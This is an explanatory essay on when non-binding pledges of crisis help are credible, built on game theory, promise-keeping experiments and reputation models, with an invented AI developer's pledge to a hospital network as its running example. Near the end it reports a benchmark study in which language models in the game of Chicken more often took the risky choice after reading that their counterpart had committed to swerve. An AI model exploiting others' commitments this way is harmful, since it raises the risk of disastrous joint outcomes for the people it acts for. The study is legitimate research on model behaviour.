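# When non-binding pledges of help in a crisis are credible

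## What a non-binding pledge of help is, and why it may not be kept

A non-binding pledge of help is a public promise to help another party if a stated kind of crisis occurs, which no court or other authority can enforce. Governments make such pledges to allies that fear an attack, donors make them to countries that may need money or supplies after a disaster, and banks make them to economies that would suffer if foreign lenders left. Companies that build advanced AI models now make them too. The promisor is the party that pledges help, and the recipient is the party that would receive it.

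A pledge is credible if keeping it will be the promisor's best choice when the crisis comes and the recipient has reason to think so. A promisor may have every reason to help but no way to show it, or a recipient may trust a promisor that will not help. Recipients who expect help also prepare less for going without it. Reliance is whatever the recipient does or leaves undone because it expects help.

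### Contracts, forecasts and threats

A contract is a promise that a court will enforce. *Enforcing Promises* (Goetz and Scott, 1980) examines American law, under which courts by default enforce promises that the parties bargained for and usually decline to enforce a one-sided pledge to confer a benefit. Courts make an exception when the recipient has run up substantial costs in reasonable reliance on the promise, so the line between binding and non-binding pledges is not sharp. Many crisis pledges are still clearly non-binding, some because they are made between governments with no court above them, and others because their wording is too loose for a judge to apply.

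When a pledge cannot be enforced, the promisor loses as well as the recipient. The economist Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, explained why, using the legal "right" of corporations to be sued. This right gives a company the power to make a promise. A company that nobody can sue will find it hard to borrow or sign a contract, because the other side cannot hold it to its word. Schelling adds that enforcement needs both an authority that can punish and some way to tell whether punishment is due.

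Schelling illustrates the second difficulty with an example from foreign aid. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, said it would give larger allotments to countries with especially sound policies. It had not yet set the base amounts, and setting them would take judgment, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had received extra aid. Schelling reports that few found the plan plausible. A pledge of "support" in an emergency that specifies no amount or date has the same defect.

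Non-enforcement does have an advantage. Goetz and Scott point out that legal penalties deter people from making useful promises. A donor that could be sued over every shortfall might well announce nothing. Without penalties, people make more promises, but each is less reliable because promisors don't have to be committed enough to risk paying for a breach.

A pledge of help also differs from a forecast. Schelling reserves the word "threat" for a declaration that one will do something one would prefer not to do when the time comes. If a householder tells a trespasser that he will call the police, and would obviously want to, Schelling suggests "warning" instead, because the householder is only giving true information about his own incentives. The same distinction applies to offers of help. If a software supplier loses income every day a customer's systems are down, its statement that it will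 repair them is a forecast. The customer can use that forecast, and needs only to believe the supplier's account of its interests. A pledge adds something to a forecast only when the promisor would otherwise prefer not to help.

Promises also differ from threats in that they cost money when they succeed. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so even a large one costs little, but anything promised beyond what was needed is a loss. Schelling notes that an offer of large help in a contingency is roughly equivalent to smaller help that is certain, with the added merit that it may arrive when the recipient needs it. Help worth $10 million in one year out of five averages $2 million a year. But the equivalence holds only on average, because the promisor pays nothing in the quiet years and then has to find the whole sum at once, perhaps when it has least to spare.

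### Reasoning backwards from the crisis

The promisor first pledges to help in a crisis. Before a crisis strikes, the recipient chooses whether to rely on the pledge or keep a backup. Once a crisis strikes, the promisor decides whether to help.

By the time the promisor must decide whether to help, it has already received whatever it gained by making the pledge. Its decision therefore depends only on whether helping or not helping is better for it at that point. If not helping is better, it will not help, and a recipient who can follow this reasoning will know that when the pledge is made.

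Game theorists call this procedure backward induction. They call a set of plans subgame perfect if each party's plan remains its best choice from every point onward, including points that nobody expects to reach. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965. According to Academia Europaea's short overview of his research, *Reinhard Selten*, his papers of 1965 and 1975 drastically reduced the number of equilibria by excluding non-credible threats. The same test excludes promises that a party would not want to keep.

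Even a sincere promise may not be credible. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise silence. Both want the promise to hold, but they may find no way to guarantee it, however desperately they search, because a freed prisoner has every reason to go to the police. Schelling suggests that a prisoner with a guilty secret can confess it to the captor, and one without a secret might commit some shameful act in front of him. The captor could then expose the prisoner if he broke his promise.

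Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, set out the general form of this problem, which economists call time inconsistency, while studying economic policy. They call a policy consistent if the choice at each date is the best one given what has already happened and given that later choices will be made the same way. They show that the plan that is best when viewed from the start is usually not consistent.

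Two periods are enough to show it. Let W be what a policymaker wants to maximise, g₁ and g₂ its policies in the two periods, and x₁ and x₂ what the public does in each. The public looks ahead, so x₁ depends on g₂ as well as on g₁. A policymaker who chooses g₂ only when the second period arrives will satisfy

∂W/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂g₂ + ∂W/∂g₂ = 0.

A policymaker who could fix g₂ at the outset would satisfy

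∂W/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂g₂ + ∂W/∂g₂ + ∂x₁/∂g₂ · (∂W/∂x₁ + ∂W/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁) = 0.

The extra term is the effect of the expected later policy on what people do earlier. By the second period x₁ is already fixed, so the term drops out of the calculation. The two choices agree only if the term was zero all along.

For a pledge, x₁ is the recipient's response to it. For example, an ally signs a treaty, a customer chooses one supplier over another, or a hospital cancels its contract with a repair firm. Wanting such a response gave the promisor a good reason to promise help and to mean it. By the time the crisis comes, the promisor already has that response.

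Kydland and Prescott's patent example has this structure. Before an invention exists, society does well to promise the inventor a monopoly. Once it exists, the efficient course is to withdraw the protection and let everybody use the invention. In their better-known example, the government wants people not to build houses in a flood plain and says that it will put up no dams or levees. People build anyway, because they know that once the houses are there the government will prefer to protect them, and it does. Time inconsistency can therefore undermine a refusal to help as well as a promise to help, depending on what the promisor prefers after the event, so it is not a general reason to expect that help will fail to come.

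The problem can arise even when policymakers are far-sighted. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker takes the whole future into account at every step, but nothing makes the later policymaker count the effect of its choice on earlier expectations. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), stresses that the problem can also arise when government and citizens have the same aims, and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, makes the same point about a society of identical households. Crisis pledges are a harder case than the one in the theory, because the promisor bears the burden of helping while most of the benefit goes to somebody else. The Academy also describes current and future policymakers as distinct players in a game. With pledges they are often different people, since the minister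 or chief executive who faces the crisis may not be the one who made the promise.

### The condition for helping

What the promisor weighs at the moment of decision fits into one line. It helps if

S + M + F + T ≥ C.

The table below gives the meaning of each letter and its value, in millions of dollars, in an invented example. In the example, an AI developer pledges to send engineers to a hospital network and give repair workers access to its most capable model if a cyberattack disables the network's systems.

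| Symbol | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The promisor's own stake in the recipient's recovery | 4 |
| M | The discomfort of breaking its word | 0 |
| F | The future value of being trusted | 0 |
| T | Any penalty for breaking the pledge that the promisor took on in advance | 0 |
| C | The cost of helping | 10 in an ordinary crisis, 40 in a severe one |

The stake of 4 might be the fees that the network pays the developer and would stop paying if the network stayed offline. This stake is 6 less than the cost of helping when that cost is 10, and 36 less when it is 40, so the pledge fails in both kinds of crisis. It fails even where help would do far more good than it costs. Suppose that an ordinary attack, without help, costs the network 20. Help that costs the developer 10 would then save the network 20 and the developer 4, but the developer considers only its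 own 4 when deciding whether to help.

Each quantity is the difference between helping and not helping, measured when the promisor must decide. M must be converted into money, most naturally as the most the promisor would pay to avoid the discomfort. Adding the terms is a simplification, because one may affect another. For example, a developer that has put down a deposit may feel less shame about forfeiting it than it would have felt about breaking a pledge with no deposit behind it.

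S would exist even if the promisor had said nothing. M and T exist because of the pledge, and F exists largely because of it. A pledge therefore changes the outcome only where S alone is less than C and the other terms make up the difference. Where S alone is enough to cover C, the pledge is only a forecast of what the promisor would do anyway.

Closing only part of the gap achieves nothing. Schelling shows this with a game in which a player commits in advance to pay a fine if he makes a certain move. The move would gain him 2, so if the fine is greater than 2, he will avoid the move and the other player knows it. If the fine is smaller, he will make the move anyway and lose the amount of the fine. In the hospital example, a penalty of 5 leaves the developer as unwilling to help as no penalty would, and a penalty of 6 is just enough to make it help in an ordinary crisis.

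For a pledge to be credible, the recipient must also be able to tell that the promisor will help. An outsider can estimate the cost of sending engineers, but S and M are harder to observe. Schelling illustrates this problem with a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court as a hostage and then cannot convince the enemy that he is fond of her.

### When the recipient should rely on a pledge

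Goetz and Scott treat a promise as information about the future, separate from the benefit it announces. That information is valuable if it is right and harmful if it is wrong. In their example, a person has $100 and plans to spend $50 in each of two periods. Somebody then promises her another $50 in the second period. She now expects to have $150, so she spends $75 in the first period. If the money comes, she has $75 left for the second and is better off for having known in advance. If it does not come, she has $25 left, a worse split than she would have chosen without the promise. Goetz and Scott call the first outcome beneficial reliance, and lawyers commonly call the second detrimental reliance.

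For a recipient deciding whether to pay for a backup, the comparison is simple. Let π be the yearly chance of a crisis, p the chance that help comes if there is one, L the loss without help and b the yearly cost of the backup. Suppose that either the backup or the promised help would prevent the whole loss. A recipient that relies on the pledge then loses L only in a year when a crisis strikes and help stays away, which costs it π(1 − p)L a year on average. Relying pays if

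π(1 − p)L ≤ b.

Suppose the hospital network has a 0.2 chance of a crisis each year, would lose 20 in a crisis without help, and can buy a backup for 2 a year. The left-hand side is then 4(1 − p), which is at most 2 when p is at least 0.5. So the network can drop its backup if it has good reason to believe the chance of help is at least one half. With the developer's current incentives, p is zero, so relying on the pledge would cost the network an average of 4 a year, twice the price of the backup.

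The probability p links the two conditions. It is the chance that S + M + F + T is at least C when a crisis comes. If something raised the developer's total from 4 to 10, the developer would help in ordinary crises but not in severe ones, and p would equal the share of crises that are ordinary. The network could then rely on the pledge if at least half of crises were ordinary.

Even that is probably too generous, because the formula uses a single figure for the loss, while help is most likely to fail in severe crises, where the damage may well be greater. If the loss in the crises that go without help averages 30, the network needs a p of about 0.67. A hospital that could not survive one very bad year should require a still higher p, whatever the average loss. A recipient whose backup costs more than πL (4 here) would go without one even if nobody had promised help, so the pledge does not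 change its preparations.

In the example, the network can't make itself safe by giving up its backup and counting on the developer to rescue a hospital in serious trouble. Schelling uses the economist Arthur Smithies's term "coercive deficiency" for deliberately forcing help in this way, as when an agency spends its annual budget so early in the year that nobody can refuse it more. The households in the flood plain get their levees in much the same way. But the tactic works only on a party whose own stake grows with the damage until it exceeds the cost of help. The developer's stake, S, is 4 however badly the network fares, so giving up the backup exposes the network without putting any pressure on the developer.

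## What a promise achieves with nothing behind it

In the hospital example, the developer's stake is 4, the cost of helping is at least 10, and the other terms in the helping condition are zero. Announcing a promise moves no money, but it could still matter in two ways. The network might learn something from it, or the developer might dislike breaking its word, which the term M represents.

### What costless words can convey

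Economists call a message cheap talk if it binds nobody, cannot be verified and does not directly change anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages can still matter because listeners act on them, and a misinformed listener makes mistakes. If those mistakes hurt the speaker too, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth. The paper disagrees both with economists who dismiss cheap talk because lying carries no penalty and with those who assume that people who can talk will reach a good outcome.

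Their example is a job applicant, Sally, whose ability the employer cannot see. The employer has a demanding job and an easy one. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job if she is able but find it too stressful if she is not, she will describe her ability truthfully, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

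Most situations lie between these extremes. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled them in 1982, and Farrell and Rabin adapt the model to the same applicant. Sally's ability is now a number, t, and she would like the employer to believe that it is t + b, where b measures how far her interests differ from the employer's. Precise claims are not credible, because if the employer marked them all down by some amount, Sally would add that amount to hers. Claims about a few broad grades of ability can be credible, because moving up a grade may exaggerate her ability more than she wants and land her in a job she cannot handle. The larger b is, the less precise the information she can convey.

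Suppose, for example, that the number of engineers the developer could spare in a crisis is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows it. The developer wants the network to believe the number is b higher than it is, because a bigger team impresses customers. It does not want to exaggerate by more than b, because a network that plans its repairs around engineers who do not exist will stay offline for longer. Suppose also that it dislikes a belief above its preferred number as much as one the same amount below.

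Let the developer choose between announcing "a small team" and "a large team", with a dividing line at a. On hearing "small" the network expects a/2 engineers on average, and on hearing "large" it expects (a + 100)/2. A developer with exactly a engineers must be indifferent between the two announcements, so the belief it would like best, a + b, must lie halfway between those two figures:

a + b = ½ · [a/2 + (a + 100)/2], which gives a = 50 − 2b.

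If b is 10, the line is at 30. The developer announces a small team when it has fewer than 30 engineers to spare and a large one otherwise, and the network can believe it. If b is 25 or more, the line is at zero or below, so the developer would always announce a large team and the network would learn nothing from the announcement.

Even when the speaker's and listener's interests overlap, a game-theoretic model can have an equilibrium in which the listener ignores whatever the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin find this implausible among people who share a language. They think people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

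Evidence from real markets suggests that signals can be informative even when they cost nothing to send. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining exchanges. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower than other items but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. They suggest that some sellers use round numbers to show that they will accept less for a quick sale. A patient seller would not copy them, because he would lose more from the lower offers than he would gain from selling faster. A developer that does not intend to help in a crisis gives up much less by promising help than a patient seller would by listing at a round number.

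### Two tests for a statement of intent

Sally's ability is already a fact when she describes it, but a pledge is about an action the speaker has yet to choose. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A message is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to do what it announces once the listener believes it. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false.

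Two friends who want to eat together can choose a restaurant with a message that passes both tests. If Susan says she is going to a certain restaurant and Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe her message.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is not credible. Farrell and Rabin present the game as a joint project in which two partners, Susan and Roberto, each choose high or low effort. Both get 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Low effort is therefore better for each of them whatever the other does. Susan's promise to work hard gives her no reason to keep it, and she would like Roberto to believe it even if she plans to be idle.

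A message can also pass one test and fail the other, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. Two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. If Artemis says she will hunt stag and Calliope believes her, Calliope will hunt stag, and Artemis then does best to keep her word, so the message is self-committing. But even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would announce stag whatever she intended, so Aumann concluded that Calliope should learn nothing from the announcement.

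Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has weight but suspect that talk would still help considerably in getting the hunters to hunt the stag. They compare it to price-fixing, where a firm wants its rival to restrict output whether or not it plans to do the same. An invitation to collude therefore has the same defect as Artemis's announcement. Competition law nevertheless discourages such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin report that the experimental evidence generally supports this policy.

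The developer's pledge to the hospital network is not self-committing. Even if the network believes it, helping in an ordinary crisis still costs the developer 10 and brings it only 4.

Whether the pledge is self-signalling depends on what the developer gains from being believed. A developer that does not intend to help loses money if the network trusts it and so drops its backup, because the network may then stay offline after an attack and stop paying its fees of 4. With a yearly crisis risk of 0.2, that loss averages 0.8 a year. If being believed brings in more than 0.8 a year, for instance by winning a contract, the developer will want the network to believe the pledge whether or not it intends to help. A hospital could therefore take a pledge more seriously from a supplier that has nothing to sell it.

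The recipient's preparations can change the result. Suppose the network could cut the cost of helping it in an ordinary crisis from 10 to 3 by setting up secure access for the developer's engineers and training its staff to work with them. The developer, with its stake of 4, would then help a prepared network but not an unprepared one. A network that believed the pledge would prepare, and its preparation would make the pledge worth keeping, so the pledge would be self-committing. Aumann's objection would still apply if the developer wanted the contract whether or not it intended to help. But the network could check the costs itself, which would give it good reason to expect help without judging the developer's sincerity.

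### What a bare pledge still does

Much of an emergency response is coordination, where the promisor and the recipient mostly want the same things. A developer willing to give some help wants hospitals to call the number its engineers answer, send the system logs those engineers need, and ask for services it can provide. Announcing these details works like Susan's message about the restaurant. The developer has no reason to name the wrong number, and if hospitals believe the announcement, it has a reason to staff the line.

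This can matter even with the developer's present incentives. Suppose an hour of expert advice costs the developer 1 and would end a minor outage that would otherwise cost it 4 in fees. The developer would gladly give the advice, but a hospital that did not know it was available might never ask. So a bare pledge can secure help that the promisor already wants to give, and can make it arrive sooner, but the pledge alone cannot secure the help that costs 10.

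Talk also helps less when several helpers have to divide the work and disagree about who should do what. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987), Farrell studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. If the firms had even a small conflict over who should enter, non-binding messages let them coordinate only some of the time. Two developers that both want to lead a widely publicised rescue and leave the routine repairs to somebody else are in a similar position. Talking beforehand would help, but they might still send two teams to one hospital and none to another.

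### Do people keep promises they could break for free?

Everything so far assumes that speakers lie whenever lying benefits them. Farrell and Rabin remark that real people lie less than that, and experiments on promises measure how much less.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, ran such an experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with 230 pairs of people who each played once. In each pair, the recipient first decided whether to trust the promisor. If the recipient declined, each got $5. If the recipient trusted, the promisor could either keep $14 and leave the recipient nothing, or cooperate and keep $10. Cooperating gave the recipient a five-in-six chance of $12 and nothing otherwise, or $10 on average, so a recipient who got nothing could not be sure that the promisor had cheated. A purely selfish promisor would keep the $14, and a recipient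 who foresaw this would decline.

In some sessions the promisor could first send the recipient a written message in his or her own words. These messages raised the share of promisors who cooperated from 44 to 67 per cent. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which refusing to trust paid each player $7, and there the share rose from 25 to 49 per cent. Messages from the recipient to the promisor had no such effect.

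Across both versions, 79 per cent of the promisors who made a promise cooperated, compared with 33 per cent of those who could have made one but did not. That gap overstates the effect of promising, since people who already meant to cooperate were probably more likely to promise. Comparing sessions with and without messages is fairer, and cooperation was about 23 percentage points higher in those with messages.

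Recipients gained on average by trusting those who had promised to cooperate. When refusing to trust paid $5, trusting was worthwhile if the chance of cooperation was at least 50 per cent, and 75 per cent of those who had promised cooperated. When refusing paid $7, the chance had to be at least 70 per cent, and 83 per cent of those who had promised cooperated, compared with 16 per cent of those who had not. These promises were not self-signalling for a selfish player, but recipients could still learn a great deal from them about who would cooperate.

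Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, meaning that people feel guilty when they give others less than those others expected. Let τ be the probability of cooperation that the promisor thinks the recipient has in mind, and let γ be the guilt the promisor feels for each dollar of disappointment. A recipient who expects cooperation with probability τ expects $10τ on average, so a promisor who keeps the $14 feels guilt worth 10γτ. The promisor cooperates if

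14 − 10γτ < 10, that is, if γτ is greater than 0.4.

On this account, a promise works by raising τ. The recipient expects more, the promisor knows it, and breaking the promise becomes more unpleasant. The players' guesses fit this explanation. In the $5 version with messages, promisors who cooperated guessed on average that recipients put the chance of cooperation at 73 per cent, while the average guess among those who did not cooperate was 45 per cent. However, the belief need not have caused the choice, because people who have decided to cooperate may assume that others expected it of them.

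A promise normally creates an obligation and an expectation at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether people keep promises to avoid guilt about disappointing others or because they want to keep their word. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, designed an experiment to separate these motives by changing some people's partners after they had talked.

In the experiment, 192 students in Jena, Germany, each played eight rounds, with a different partner every time. The two students in a pair exchanged short messages, and most promised to cooperate if chosen to decide. The computer then picked one of them to choose between the same options as in Santa Barbara, now in euros. The decider could keep 14, or take 10 and give the other student a good chance of 12. Before the decision, Vanberg gave the deciders in half of the pairs a new partner from another pair. These deciders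 knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation, but recipients did not know whether a switch had taken place.

A recipient who had been promised cooperation therefore expected it just as much whoever was deciding. Yet deciders honoured their own promises more often than a stranger's, which they should not have done if guilt about expectations explained promise-keeping. Students who had promised to cooperate did so in 73 per cent of cases when they faced the person they had promised. When they faced somebody who held another student's promise, they cooperated in 54 per cent, even though they thought this person's expectations were about as high. The rate was almost the same, 52 per cent, when the new partner held no promise and so had lower expectations.

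This is good evidence that many people want to keep their own word, whatever others expect. But expectations may matter too. In Vanberg's regressions, students who thought their partner expected more were still more likely to cooperate, and he notes that guilt could be part of the reason. The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of students, because students within a session influenced one another and the main tests treat the six sessions as six observations.

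In both experiments, many people act the same with or without a promise. In a separate comparison with fixed partners, Vanberg found that cooperation rose from 51 per cent without communication to 74 per cent with it. Cooperating cost the decider 4 euros. About half of the students therefore met the helping condition without a promise, roughly another quarter met it when they could talk and make promises, and the rest kept the money.

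### Later tests

*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the Santa Barbara experiment with a double-blind procedure. The procedure was meant to remove any concern the students had about their reputation with the experimenters, which might have explained their behaviour in the original. The repeat's results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Promises on the go* reports two preregistered experiments with 406 German students at a cafeteria. In one, students received €4 and promised to pay back at least half. They faced no foreseeable penalty for breaking the promise, but 63 per cent kept it, while only 22 per cent paid money back in a control group that was free to keep it all. In the other, 54 per cent kept a promise to put a stamp on a postcard and send it. Older and broader evidence comes from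 David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of experiments on conversation and cooperation from 1958 to 1992, which Vanberg cites among the work showing that talk has large effects.

The wording matters, however. In *Broken Promises* (2008), a follow-up to their original study, Charness and Dufwenberg let promisors send only a ready-made promise or nothing. These promises were much less effective than messages people had written themselves. A company's pledge is closer to the ready-made kind, because lawyers and press officers usually draft it, it addresses thousands of possible recipients, and the executive who will have to honour it may not have written any of it.

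### High stakes and changing staff

To make the pledge to the hospital network credible, M would have to be $6 million in an ordinary crisis and $36 million in a severe one. The students who cooperated gave up $4 in California, €4 in Jena and €2 at the cafeteria.

Whether the results carry over depends partly on why people keep their promises. If they feel a fixed discomfort at breaking their word, a cost of several million will outweigh it. If they feel guilty about disappointing others, the guilt could grow with the damage. Suppose the network loses L without help and expects help with probability τ. Its disappointment is then τL, and M is γτL. An ordinary attack costs the network 20, so M reaches 6 when γτ is 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 at which a student in Santa Barbara would cooperate. With the earlier figure of 30 for the loss in a severe crisis, γτ would have to be 1.2, so the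 developer would have to mind each dollar of the network's disappointment more than a dollar of its own. Even if guilt grows with the damage, then, it is far more likely to make the developer keep its pledge in an ordinary crisis than in a severe one. Nobody in these experiments faced losses of this size, and it would be rash to assume that guilt per dollar stays the same when the sums are a million times larger.

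An organisation can't feel guilt, so if M exists for a company or a government, it is because particular people in it would be uncomfortable breaking a pledge. It's hard to say whether this makes M larger or smaller. An executive who honours a pledge spends the shareholders' money, so a little personal shame might be enough to make them spend a large sum. But the executive also has duties to those shareholders, and may feel that being generous with their money is worse than breaking the pledge. A board or a committee can also share out the decision until no one feels responsible for it.

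Changes of staff are a clearer problem. A new chief executive inherits the recipients' expectations without having made the promise. Vanberg's students were in a similar position when they were switched to a recipient who had received a promise from someone else, and they behaved as if no promise existed. But the students were strangers to one another, while a successor speaks for the same company and may regard its word as her own, a difference Vanberg did not test. A recipient that is counting on somebody's sense of honour should still ask whether that person will be there when the crisis comes. A pledge that the current leadership publicly repeats in its own words, to named recipients, should have a better chance of being kept than one it has inherited.

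A guilt-averse developer will find a pledge easier to break if the network openly doubts it and keeps its backup, because the developer will think the network expects less and a broken promise would do less harm. I would not advise a hospital to give up its backup for that reason, since it would certainly lose protection for only a speculative gain in M.

### How AI models respond to somebody else's promise

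AI models may increasingly advise the recipients of pledges or act for them, so it matters how models respond to promises. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a larger study of language models in strategic games. They wrote 1,535 high-stakes scenarios on subjects such as arms control and medical trials, each structured as a simple two-player game. They measured how often two copies of a model, choosing separately, reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

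For six of the models, the researchers then added a sentence or two to each scenario. In one variant, the other party had sent a private message saying it intended to cooperate. In another, it had signed a binding contract to do so, with penalties. Other variants described a penalty contract covering both sides, a payment for cooperating, and advice from a trusted mediator.

Without any addition, the models reached the best joint outcome in 62 per cent of cases. The contract raised this by 3 percentage points and the mediator by 31. Cobben and colleagues say that all five additions helped, but they do not give a separate figure for messages in their discussion. Without any addition, the models reached a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice, in 44 per cent of cases. Messages raised this by 8 percentage points and contracts by 10.

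Messages and contracts had a harmful effect in the game of Chicken that the average does not show. In this game, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. A driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, but the result is disastrous if both go straight. Both models went straight in 6 per cent of cases with no message or contract, 26 per cent when each read that the other intended to swerve, and 38 per cent when each read that the other had signed a contract to swerve. The models often took the other's commitment to swerve as a reason to go straight, and did so more often when the commitment sounded firmer.

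The experiment tests how models treat another party's promise, not whether they keep their own. Each model read that its counterpart had made a commitment, but nothing held the counterpart to it, so even the "binding" contract was only a sentence in a prompt. The six models are older than those now in use, and the wider study found that models' choices depended heavily on how it presented the game. The crashes still illustrate the danger of taking a larger risk because someone else has made a promise, as a hospital does when it drops its backup after reading a firm-sounding pledge.

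## Reputation as the reason to help

If the developer refuses to help the hospital network, it saves money at once, but other hospitals may notice and stop believing its promises. The developer would then lose F, the future value of trust. F has been zero so far because nobody's later behaviour depended on what the developer did in the crisis.

### The value of future trust

Suppose hospitals pay more for a supplier they trust to rescue them, though they don't rescue it in return. From next year on, their trust in the pledge is worth v a year to the developer, after subtracting the average yearly cost of keeping the promise. Suppose also that after one broken promise, no hospital ever trusts the developer again.

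The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the developer gives to a benefit one year later. If δ is 0.8, a million dollars next year counts for as much as $800,000 now. Breaking the promise then costs the developer

F = δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ).

If trust is worth 3 a year (v = 3) and δ is 0.8, F is 12. In an ordinary crisis, S + F is 16 and helping costs 10, so the developer helps. In a severe crisis, helping costs 40, so it refuses. Trust would have to be worth three times as much, 9 a year, for the developer to help.

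A developer that refuses to help in severe crises will lose the hospitals' trust sooner or later, so that trust is worth less to it today. If half of all crises are severe and v stays at 3, F falls to about 8.6, which is still enough to make it help in ordinary crises. The developer could avoid losing trust by openly excluding any rescue costing more than $16 million from its pledge. It could then stay out of a severe crisis without breaking its word, though hospitals would pay less for the pledge.

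One hospital network's trust is not enough to make the pledge worth keeping. The network saves 2 a year by dropping its backup, so it would pay at most 2 a year for the pledge. Even if every crisis is ordinary, helping costs the developer 6 more than its stake in one year out of five, which averages 1.2 a year. That leaves the developer at most 0.8 a year, so F is at most 3.2 and S + F at most 7.2, less than the 10 that helping costs. v can therefore reach 3 only if other hospitals watch how the developer treats this network.

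They must also act on what they see. According to the folk theorem in game theory, when patient parties deal with one another indefinitely, many patterns of behaviour are self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep to the pattern at every point. In one such pattern, hospitals abandon a developer that breaks its word. In another, they never rely on the developer and it never helps, so F is zero. The formula gives the value of trust if hospitals follow the first pattern, but it does not predict whether they will.

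### The last crisis

The sum for F has no last term. This matters because a developer that knew which crisis would be its last would have no future trust to protect in that crisis. Its only reason to help would be its stake of 4, which is not enough, so it would refuse. Hospitals would foresee this, so helping in the second-to-last crisis could not win their trust, and the developer would refuse then too. By the same reasoning, it would refuse in every earlier crisis, including the first.

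Selten showed this with a chain store that faces a new local competitor in one town after another. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the market, and by backward induction it never fights, even to frighten off later competitors. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that this conclusion can be overturned by a slight suspicion among competitors that the chain is of a type that enjoys fighting. An ordinary chain will then fight as well, because giving way even once would reveal that it is ordinary. In the paper's example, a competitor gains a half if the chain gives way and loses a half if it fights. Even if competitors see only one chance in a thousand that the chain enjoys fighting, they stay out while more than ten towns remain.

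Promises of help work in much the same way. Suppose the developer is either reliable, and helps in every crisis, or an opportunist, which helps only when that pays, and that an opportunist gains more from another round of trust than it spends on helping. As before, the network relies on the pledge only if the chance of help is at least one half. In the last crisis only a reliable developer helps, so the chance that the developer is reliable must be at least one half. In the crisis before that, an opportunist helps at a rate that leads hospitals that see the help to put the chance that the developer is reliable at exactly one half. The total chance of help is then twice the initial chance that the developer is reliable, so an initial chance of one quarter is enough. With three crises left an eighth is enough, and with four a sixteenth.

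Patience matters here too. Kreps and Wilson find that a chain gives in to the first challenge if its discount factor δ is below 1/(a + 1), where a is the value of keeping one competitor out divided by the cost of one fight. The formula for F gives the same condition. The developer's trust is worth 3 a year and helping costs it a net 6, so a is one half and δ must be at least two thirds.

Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that reputation can matter even if every competitor knows what the chain is like, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Similarly, a developer could have reason to help even if every hospital privately regards it as an opportunist, because it may believe that some hospitals are undecided and want to impress them. Milgrom and John Roberts formalized this in a companion paper, which also allowed for a continuous range of types. Drew Fudenberg and David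 Levine later showed that a sufficiently patient player with such a reputation does almost as well, on average, as it would if it could bind itself from the start.

These results depend on what observers suspect. Kreps and Wilson thought that a theorist could probably produce any outcome by choosing the small doubt cleverly enough, and that game theory doesn't help in choosing it. So the model explains how a reputation for helping can survive if hospitals think some developers would help however much they lost by it, but only evidence about hospitals can establish whether they think so.

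### What a rescue proves

Observers can learn the developer's type only from behaviour that differs between types. Let μ be the chance that hospitals give to the developer being reliable, and h the chance that an opportunist would help in a given crisis. If the developer helps, Bayes' rule raises μ to

μ / (μ + (1 − μ)h).

Suppose μ starts at 0.5. In an easy crisis, where helping takes little sacrifice, an opportunist helps 80 per cent of the time. If the developer helps in three easy crises, μ rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8³), or 0.66. In a hard crisis an opportunist helps only 10 per cent of the time, so helping once raises μ from 0.5 to 0.91. The developer would have to help in eleven easy crises to raise μ as much.

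At the start, a hospital's chance of getting help in the next hard crisis is 0.55, because an opportunist occasionally helps too. Three easy rescues raise it to 0.70, and one hard rescue raises it to 0.92. A long list of support calls answered on time should therefore reassure a hospital much less than one expensive rescue of a customer that paid the developer little.

If a hard rescue wins a lot of trust, an opportunist also has more reason to attempt one, so a rescue is weaker evidence of a developer's type. In Kreps and Wilson's model, when so many rounds remain that even an ordinary chain is certain to fight, competitors learn nothing from watching it fight. Similarly, hospitals can get help from a developer for years and find out whether it is an opportunist only when it has little left to gain from their trust.

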